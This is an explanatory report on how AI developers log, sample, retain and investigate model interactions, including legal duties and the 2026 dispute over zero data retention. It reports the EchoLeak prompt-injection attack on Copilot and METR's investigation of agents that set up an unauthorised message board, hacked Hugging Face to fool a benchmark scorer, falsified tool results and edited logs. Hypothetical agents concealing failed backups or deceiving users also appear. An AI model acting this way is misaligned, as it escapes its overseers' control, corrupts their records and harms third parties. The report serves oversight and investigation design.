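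### Testing OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Both figures measure what users wrote, not how often the model made mistakes.

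The two figures differ in definition as well as unit, because the message figure includes implicit signs. The user figure is also more sensitive to occasional false flags. If each active user sent 100 messages a week and false flags were independent, one false flag in every 67,000 messages would wrongly flag 0.15% of users.

OpenAI gives no sample size, margin of error or inclusion probabilities, and doesn't say which products or users the estimates cover. It says its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall, but it doesn't give the false-positive or false-negative rate or report any correction for these errors. The table shows what the 0.05% figure would mean under different assumed error rates.

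| Assumed recall | Assumed false-positive rate | True share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% | 0.098% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.050% |
| 80% | 0.04% | 0.013% |
| Any | 0.05% | 0% |

The last row isn't believable, since some ChatGPT users certainly express suicidal thoughts. But the first three rows differ by a factor of nearly eight, and OpenAI has published nothing that rules any of them out. Testing the system on 60,000 messages confirmed to be harmless would narrow the range considerably. If the system flagged none of them, its false-positive rate would almost certainly be below 0.005%, a tenth of the measured figure.

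The estimate is still useful for deciding whether to act. Even if the true share of users were a tenth of what OpenAI reported, it would be 15,000 people in every 100 million weekly users. The estimate is much less useful as a baseline for measuring trends. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable.

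Readers also can't safely combine OpenAI's figure of 50 suicidal messages per 100,000 with its other figures. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses. Dividing 3.7 by 50 gives about 7%, but this has no clear meaning as the share of suicidal messages the model handles unsafely, because the two figures come from different periods, models and definitions, and possibly different groups of users.

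OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave about 65% fewer undesirable responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide. A comparison like this can be more reliable than either rate alone, because the grader's unknown recall cancels out if it is the same for both models. But if the grader caught 80% of the old model's bad responses and only 40% of the new one's, the measured rate would fall by half even if the behavior hadn't changed. False positives don't cancel out. If there were three false flags alongside ten real failures before the update, and three alongside two after it, an 80% reduction would appear as 62%.

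## What must a kept record contain, and which records does the law require?

An analyst can correct an incident count for discarded records only if each kept record includes the probability that the system would keep it. An investigator trying to explain a single incident needs much more, starting with everything the model read before it acted.

### What an investigator needs

In 2025, security researchers found a flaw, EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by emailing its user hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that nobody can tell from the public advisories why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. It may have mistaken them for the user's, or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an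 investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and its output.

Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to faults in how developers built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and errors the agent made. The table is adapted from their list of the records needed to tell these causes apart.

| Part of the record | What an investigator can check with it |
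|---|---|
| The user's request and everything else the model read, such as web pages and emails | Whether false information or a hidden instruction misled the model |
| The model's responses and written reasoning | Whether it misunderstood the task or knowingly broke a rule |
| Tool calls, their results and any errors | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported doing |
| The system prompt and the output of other components, including classifiers | Whether the fault lay outside the model, and whether a safeguard reacted |
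| Exact versions and settings of the model, classifiers and tools | Whether an update caused the problem |
| The time of each action | What happened first |
| Pseudonymous account and session identifiers | Whether several incidents involve the same user |

A pseudonymous identifier is a code that stands in for the user's name. Investigators can use it to link a user's conversations without learning who the user is, as long as the developer separately stores the key that matches codes to names.

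Even a complete transcript can lack information an investigator needs. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. If an agent uses a web browser, the transcript may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. To rerun the incident, the investigator also needs the same model version and each tool's starting state, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

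A transcript also doesn't show why the system was set up as it was. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to work out which version of the model was running, which prompt template and settings it used, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organizations, these details are scattered across configuration files, software tools and emails.

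Ojewale and colleagues recommend a single chronological record that links every technical change to the person who authorized it. The log entry for each interaction then needs only a configuration number, which an investigator can use to look up the rest.

They also want this record to be tamper-evident. A common method is to store a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If someone later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which reveals the change. This method can't show that an entry was false when the system wrote it.

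### What a statistician needs

For statistics, the record should also include the rules that selected the interaction, their versions at the time, and the resulting inclusion probability. It should specify whether the system selected a response, a conversation or an agent's whole run.

More than one rule may apply to the same interaction. Suppose a trigger keeps one in 100 of the interactions it flags, and a separate baseline draw keeps one in 10,000 of all interactions. A flagged interaction's inclusion probability is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 1.01%. An analyst can calculate this only if the record lists every rule that could have kept the interaction, including the rules that didn't.

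Later deletions also change the probability that a conversation is kept. If the system keeps one in 100 conversations and deletes nine-tenths of them at random after 30 days, each remaining conversation had a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving both steps. An analyst who used the original probability would underestimate the total by a factor of ten.

Some records have no known probability of selection, such as those the developer kept because a user complained. The developer should mark these records and leave them out of weighted estimates unless a random draw or a trigger with a known keeping rate also selected them.

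### Scores, summaries and full transcripts

A developer can keep some interactions in more detail than others. The options include classifier scores alone, a summary with identifying details removed, and a full transcript containing everything in the investigator's table. The table below compares what a developer could learn from each months later.

| Later question | Scores only | Redacted summary | Full transcript |
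|---|---|---|---|
| How often did an existing trigger fire? | Yes | Only if stored with the scores | Yes |
| Was a particular flag correct? | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| Did a newly discovered behavior occur? | No | Only if the summary mentions it | Usually |
| Did a hidden instruction cause the behavior? | No | Only if the summarizer noticed it | Usually |
| Can someone rerun the incident? | No | No | Only if the model and tools are still available |

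Ezell and colleagues recommend giving different readers different levels of detail. An incident report could contain a redacted log, while the developer keeps the complete one for investigators who ask for it. They suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it for serious cases or riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Zero data retention agreements may leave investigators with little to examine, so they suggest strictly limiting which customers can have them.

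### The records behind METR's Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. So investigators had to reconstruct it from whatever the company's systems had saved.

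Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their two main sources. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning.

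The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that their main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Scores from a cyberattack classifier could not have shown whether any agent considered alerting a human, but the investigators could check by searching every transcript. They found between three and six agents that considered it, none of which alerted a human.

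The first transcripts OpenAI provided covered much less of the attack. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for terms linked to known steps of the break-in. To see what was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The keyword search had worked like a trigger with about 30% recall, and the investigators discovered this only because they could sample from the board as a second source.

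OpenAI later used a simpler rule, selecting runs that mentioned the board's location, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely agent behind six more. With one miss in 100, they could be 95% confident that the transcripts included the agents that wrote at least about 95% of the board's messages. The check does not cover agents that communicated only by other means, although METR believes that other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

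METR also lists several gaps and weaknesses in the records:

- The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent had seen a clock, and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- Resets of the agents' computing environments had erased an estimated 3% to 4% of their activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also ended too early.
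- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't exclude it.
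- The investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

The falsified tool results are the most worrying for anyone designing a log. A hash chain would not have exposed them, because the results were already false when the system saved them. A developer could check for falsified results by having the tool's server keep a separate log that the agent can't reach, then comparing the two logs. Separate logging protected some of the evidence in this case. Agents edited the logs they could find, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which came from another mechanism.

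Full transcripts also let the investigators correct bad summaries. The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. In one case, an agent had described a malicious submission to Hugging Face in innocent terms, and the AI summary didn't make the deception clear. If OpenAI had kept only the summary, nobody could have corrected it. METR expects that other errors remain.

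Readers outside OpenAI have much less evidence. The company limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others and marked places where it was unsure what the original meant. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed earlier, and OpenAI requested the other. The investigators didn't examine how the behavior arose in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

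### Legal duties to keep and report

OpenAI shared these records voluntarily. The table lists the main EU and US rules as of December 2026. None of them requires a developer to routinely keep all its ordinary chat logs.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach ordinary chats? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; not yet in force | Only if the system is high-risk |
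| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | Only incidents involving high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Only as evidence about an incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a | Keeping whatever data the EU's AI Office orders a company to keep | Yes, if an order covers them |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Only as evidence about an incident |
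| US law on child sexual abuse material | Reports of apparent material, and preservation of what was reported | Only once the provider knows of it |
| A court's preservation order | Keeping possible evidence for a lawsuit | Yes, if the order covers them |

The AI Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article refers to events, not complete conversations, so a list of times, versions and decisions may sometimes be enough.

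According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require otherwise. *Record keeping*, from the appliedAI Institute, gives the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Six months would be long enough for the earlier example of invented test results.

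These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The regulation left Article 73's starting date of August 2026 unchanged. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before then.

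Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report incidents under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. Those who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, must make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and include the chain of events and an analysis of the causes. They must keep their documentation of incidents, but not all their traffic, for at least five years.

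The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, order a company to keep any data needed to check its compliance with the Act. This power applies to most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, whether or not they are high-risk, so an order could cover ordinary ChatGPT or Claude conversations.

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. Under the law, a critical safety incident includes a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably qualify only if it met the second description.

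California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours for the most urgent risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the required contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The law doesn't require transcripts. Outsiders can't obtain the reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), but starting in 2027 the state will publish its own report on incidents.

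US law requires an online service provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the contents of the report for one year. OpenAI and Anthropic both report under this law. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material.

Court orders can require companies to keep much more. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in copyright lawsuits. The order covered consumer accounts and many programs that call the model directly, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025. The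 company said it stored the preserved data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it, so the order did little to help safety researchers.

The incident-reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. A developer with poor logs may discover, and so report, fewer incidents. OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have produced a report before the attack ended.

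## How do privacy commitments limit what can be kept?

Privacy law and customer contracts often require a developer to delete ordinary conversations, and few laws require it to keep them. Under some contracts, the records are kept on the customer's servers, where the developer's staff can't read them.

### Retention windows in late 2026

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to prevent harm. The logs can contain classifier outputs as well as prompts and responses, so OpenAI normally deletes all three together.

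Approved customers can choose zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI leaves their prompts and responses out of these logs. OpenAI's documentation treats classifier outputs separately from customer content, so OpenAI may keep a score longer than the text it describes. OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Some features aren't eligible for ZDR, including the Agents API, which runs long tasks and stores its data until someone deletes it.

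Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days from what it calls Covered Models, which it considers capable enough to be especially dangerous if misused. It then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026: three versions of Claude Fable, which are generally available, and three of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Businesses can still use other Claude models under their existing agreements, including those for zero data retention (ZDR).

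Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (DeepLearning.AI, September 2026). Its 2024 policy had the same limit and allowed it to keep classifier scores for seven years. Its current pages on Covered Models don't give a retention period for scores.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's zero-data-retention controls don't apply to its consumer plans. In 2025, ChatGPT kept consumers' chats until they deleted them, then normally erased them within 30 days. That year, Anthropic normally kept consumer chats for 30 days, or for five years if the user let it train models on them. A developer may therefore be able to search much further back in consumer chats than in business traffic.

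### What the GDPR asks of a random sample

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers *personal data*, meaning information about an identifiable person. A company may collect such data only for specified purposes. Under the principle of *data minimization*, it may use only the data it needs for those purposes. Under *storage limitation*, it may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs to, but the GDPR doesn't set a maximum number of days.

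A developer would find it hard to justify keeping every unflagged conversation in case it proves useful someday. A sample chosen to answer a particular question is much easier to defend. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the rate of a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 interactions, with a standard error of 10% of that rate. The developer needs about 10 million interactions, or 1% of one day's traffic on the illustrative service. Once a grader has labeled them, the developer can keep the labels and delete the text.

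The developer also has to justify how long it keeps records. It could cite the weeks it takes to notice a new behavior and build a detector, or how long an attack typically lasts. Anthropic's help pages explain why it needs records from more than one point in time, but they don't show how many more attacks it detects with 30 days of records than with seven.

The GDPR allows longer storage for statistical purposes, with safeguards, but its explanatory notes exclude using statistical data to make decisions about particular people. A developer that keeps a random sample to measure prevalence therefore can't rely on this allowance if it also searches the sample for users to ban. It would need a separate justification for that use, and a specific exception for especially sensitive details, such as health, religion or sex life, which any large random sample of chats will contain.

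Honoring users' requests to erase their data can distort the statistics. Suppose users delete 10% of ordinary conversations but 40% of conversations about self-harm. The share of self-harm conversations in the remaining sample would be about two-thirds of the true share. The developer can avoid this by labeling the sample promptly and keeping anonymous totals.

When data comes from a business customer, the customer is usually the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the personal data, and the developer is a *processor*, which follows the customer's instructions. A developer that keeps the data for its own safety research becomes a controller responsible for that use, and the customer has to make sure it is allowed to share the data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes storage by the developer as awkward for European companies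 to approve.

### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule on June 9, 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use the new models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker submits the same request in hundreds of wordings, expecting the model to refuse most but answer one. The individual requests in espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless.

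Anthropic said its staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log would record each access.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning, also declined because it didn't want to expose its private questions, so the rule prevented an independent test of the model. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. Anthropic still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

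OpenAI didn't adopt it. On August 19, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to continue zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across interactions. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the threat. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

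Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to receive the alert and leave the case with the customer.

Anthropic then moved toward OpenAI's position. On September 1, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that lets customers store the monitoring data themselves. Anthropic said it had developed EFS with more than 100 customers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention.

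This temporary arrangement leaves the kind of gap that Anthropic introduced the June rule to close. Anthropic limits the risk by offering zero data retention mainly for customers' internal business applications and by excluding the Mythos models. Its real-time classifiers also still check all traffic, but Anthropic itself argued that checking requests one at a time isn't enough.

OpenAI began rolling out PSP on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the technology consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, and by late November its documentation was citing an appendix to the paper.

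It was less clear whether Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) had begun rolling out. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout already under way. The page on Covered Models, which includes models designated on November 9, still describes the rollout as upcoming and offers temporary zero data retention (ZDR) until then.

OpenAI's commitment to ZDR also has exceptions. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it gives written notice. It may then store the customer's content under Private Retention, in encrypted logs that people review only if the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead use Safety Retention, which lets people read content that its classifiers flag. Safety Retention is similar to Anthropic's June policy, but it applies only to flagged content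 from customers OpenAI has notified.

### How the two designs work

Under PSP with ZDR, OpenAI's classifiers check each interaction as usual. If a classifier refers an interaction for further checks or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and saves them in the customer's cloud storage. Convective reports that these records expire after 30 days and that the customer must not delete them earlier. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored, but no copy of the text.

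Automated systems then analyze related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and choose whether to send OpenAI any content, for example to appeal a restriction.

Under EFS, Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of the customer's traffic to detect serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Customers can separately choose to store the data themselves, manage the encryption keys and have no Anthropic employee review the content. The table compares EFS with the two forms of PSP, assuming the customer chooses all three.

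| | PSP, customer's storage | PSP, OpenAI's storage | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft cloud account | OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer's Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The customer can add a key that OpenAI doesn't have | The customer, according to OpenAI's August preview | The customer |
| What the system saves for review | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Activity data from a rolling window |
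| Who receives the full alert | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff learn | Category and severity | Category and severity | Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify this |

A system that saves only selected interactions may miss an attack with few steps. In Houze's example, each of the two questions might look ordinary on its own. If PSP had a hypothetical 10% chance of saving each one independently, it would save both questions only 1% of the time. It would do much better against a best-of-N attack with 500 requests, because it would save about 50 of them.

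A system that saves everything in its window doesn't have this problem, but it can still miss an attack that lasts longer than the window. Accounts differ on whether EFS customers can choose their own window. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day requirement remains, while The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer chose seven days, the system couldn't connect attack steps ten days apart.

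The developer's software can still read encrypted conversations, since it has to decrypt them before scanning them. The customer's key protects the stored records from the developer's employees and any intruder who copies the storage. The customer still has to trust that the scanning program sends the developer only what the agreement allows.

Gogia thinks such systems are feasible and that verifying them is the difficult part. When the companies announced their plans, neither had published an independent audit. Customers could have more confidence if special hardware released the key only to a program whose code they or an auditor had approved.

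### What a developer loses when it can't read a flagged event

A developer that receives only an alert's category and severity can't check whether the alert is correct. Suppose a monitor reads a random sample of 100,000 business interactions, and an agent deceives its user in 10 of them. The monitor catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 100 others. One reviewer with access to the text could check all 109 in under an hour. Without the text, the developer knows only that the monitor flagged 109 interactions for deception, and can't tell that this is about 11 times the true number.

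The customer's staff could check the alerts and send the developer only their verdicts. This would keep the text private and still let the developer estimate the share of alerts that were correct, as long as customers returned a verdict on every alert or on a random sample. If customers responded only to appeal, the developer would learn mostly about false alarms that had caused trouble. A company that confirmed an employee's misconduct might prefer to deal with it privately and not tell the developer.

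Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as when someone steals its login details. If the customer is the attacker, the alert tips it off, and it can change its methods. Under PSP, OpenAI also learns the category and severity, so it can still restrict the account. Anthropic says its enforcement systems cover customers using temporary ZDR, but its announcement of EFS doesn't explain how it would respond to a malicious customer.

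Finding missed events is harder because someone must check interactions that the monitor didn't flag. PSP's sampling rule could provide these, since it can select interactions that no classifier refers. But if the monitor misses one event in every 100,000 interactions, the customer's staff would have to read for about 830 hours, on average, to find one. A stronger model could read the sample inside the customer's storage instead. The developer would still have trouble measuring that model's errors, because it couldn't read the interactions on which the model and the monitor disagreed.

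The developer also can't use missed events and false alarms to train a better detector unless customers share them. It could, in principle, send a new detector to the customer's storage and run it on the past 30 days of records without seeing the text. This would work for a behavior someone had already described, but it would be much less useful for finding something like calculator hacking, which probably wouldn't have been on a list of alert categories before OpenAI discovered it.

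Analyzing each customer separately can also help attackers. In an earlier example, 13 mildly suspicious requests from one account together raised a one-in-a-million suspicion to better than even. If the attacker sent seven of them through one company's account and six through another's, the suspicion would reach only about 0.2% at the first company and 0.07% at the second. Neither company would be likely to receive an alert, so the developer would have no alerts to combine.

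The monitoring systems could also send the developer scores below the alert threshold, which would let it look for related activity at several companies. But a steady stream of scores would reveal more about each customer's work, and linking accounts across companies would require a shared identifier.

The same difficulty affects faults in the model itself. Suppose an agent conceals a failed backup once at each of 40 companies. Each company sees one strange event and may dismiss it. The developer sees 40 alerts in the same category, so it knows that something is wrong, but it still needs transcripts from several companies to find out whether the alerts have the same cause. OpenAI's design allows customers to share transcripts but doesn't require it.

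### The customers' case

Many customers have promised confidentiality to people who never agreed to let an AI developer read their information. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports about patients. Anthropic acknowledges that strict rules often govern who may see this material and that customers already have staff trained and cleared to review it. A reviewer at the developer may understand AI misuse better than those staff do but have no right to read the material.

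OpenAI also shares some flagged content with outside contractors, whose platform keeps samples during the review. A customer that lets a developer store its data may have to notify its own customers and update its contracts with them. The customer may break its own promises by sharing the data, even if the developer never misuses it.

Customers also have reason to worry about breaches. Suppose the developer stores the records of 1,000 companies together, and there is a 1% chance each year that an intruder copies them all. If each company stored its own records with the same 1% risk, the expected number of companies affected each year would be the same, ten. But a breach of the shared store would expose all 1,000 at once, and the store would be a more attractive target. This argument is weaker for a company whose security is worse than the developer's.

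Separate storage also avoids keeping a copy at the developer, which would be another place to attack. The customer often already holds the documents and code that it sends to the model, so keeping the conversations in the same protected environment may add little risk. OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems in July 2026, so customers can't assume that a leading developer's infrastructure is secure.

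A court can also demand any records that exist. The 2025 preservation order spared ZDR customers because OpenAI didn't have their conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has explained whether a lawsuit against the developer could reach logs on a customer's servers. It also criticizes the developers' discretion over what counts as unsafe, which makes it hard for customers to predict when someone might read their data.

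A typical business's records are unlikely to reveal a rare event. If a serious behavior occurs once in a million interactions and a company has 100,000 interactions a month, the company would hand over, on average, ten months of records for each event, nearly all of them harmless. The company bears the privacy risk for all these records, while the benefit goes mostly to other people, because the developer can use the event to improve a monitor that protects everyone.

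A strict rule can also leave the developer with fewer records to learn from. If a bank stops using Fable because of the 30-day requirement, Anthropic loses the bank's business and logs, and the bank may switch to a model with weaker monitoring. EFS and PSP could therefore improve safety even though they give the developer less information about each event.

Anthropic's announcement of EFS includes enthusiastic statements from banks and technology companies. Several mention control of data and keys, so the statements are good evidence of what customers wanted. They are weaker evidence of how well the system detects misuse, because Anthropic selected them and published them before the rollout.

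Under EFS, customers who use their own cloud accounts pay for storage, reading, writing and data transfers. Storage itself would cost very little at the text prices assumed earlier. The larger burden is securing the records, responding to alerts and making the customer's own deletion rules fit the monitoring system. In Gogia's view, ZDR moves the work of investigation to the customer.

A customer could keep most of this protection and still help the developer investigate the worst events. It could agree in advance to return a verdict on every alert and to share the relevant transcript if its own staff confirmed an event in the highest severity tier. Staff could first remove client names and unrelated documents. The developer would get far less than full access, but more than it gets when sharing is entirely voluntary.

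### Removing personal details

Developers can reduce privacy risk by removing names, addresses and other personal details before they store a conversation. A program can find email addresses and phone numbers by their format, while a language model can look for details with no fixed format, such as a job or family relationship. The program can then delete each detail or replace it with a code.

If a developer replaces names with codes but keeps the key that matches them, the record is still personal data under the GDPR. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous information, but to decide whether a record is anonymous, the developer has to consider all the means that someone could reasonably use to identify the person.

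Redaction is more likely to miss a personal detail in a long record. Suppose a program removes each detail with 99% reliability, independently of the others. A conversation with 20 details then has an 18% chance of keeping at least one, and an agent's run with 500 has a more than 99% chance. The records most useful for investigating agents are long, so they are among the hardest to clean.

Summaries work better, but some still contain identifying information. Anthropic found it in 1.5% of Clio's summaries, and at that rate one day's traffic on the illustrative service would produce 15 million such summaries.

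Removing every name from a record may not hide someone with an unusual combination of characteristics. Suppose that in a country of 60 million people, one in 2,000 lives in a certain town, one in 500 has a certain job and one in 100 has a certain illness. If these characteristics are independent, the expected number of people with all three is 0.6. A record that mentions all three probably describes just one person, even though no single detail would identify anyone.

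Rare incidents are especially easy to recognize. If an agent deletes a hospital's appointment system, a local newspaper may report the date and the hospital's name. Anyone who reads a redacted transcript of the incident could match it to the article, and the transcript might then reveal private details that the newspaper didn't publish.

The developer could make the event harder to recognize by replacing the date with a year and the appointment system with "a database". But an investigator may need the exact time, file names and commands to find out why the agent deleted the database. In the EchoLeak attack, for example, redacting the contents of the attacker's email would have removed the main evidence.

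Redaction is much more useful for a large baseline sample than for a serious incident. An analyst estimating how often agents delete databases rarely needs to know who owned them. For an incident that needs investigation, the developer or customer can keep the full transcript separately, encrypt it, allow only a few named people to open it, and set a date to delete it.
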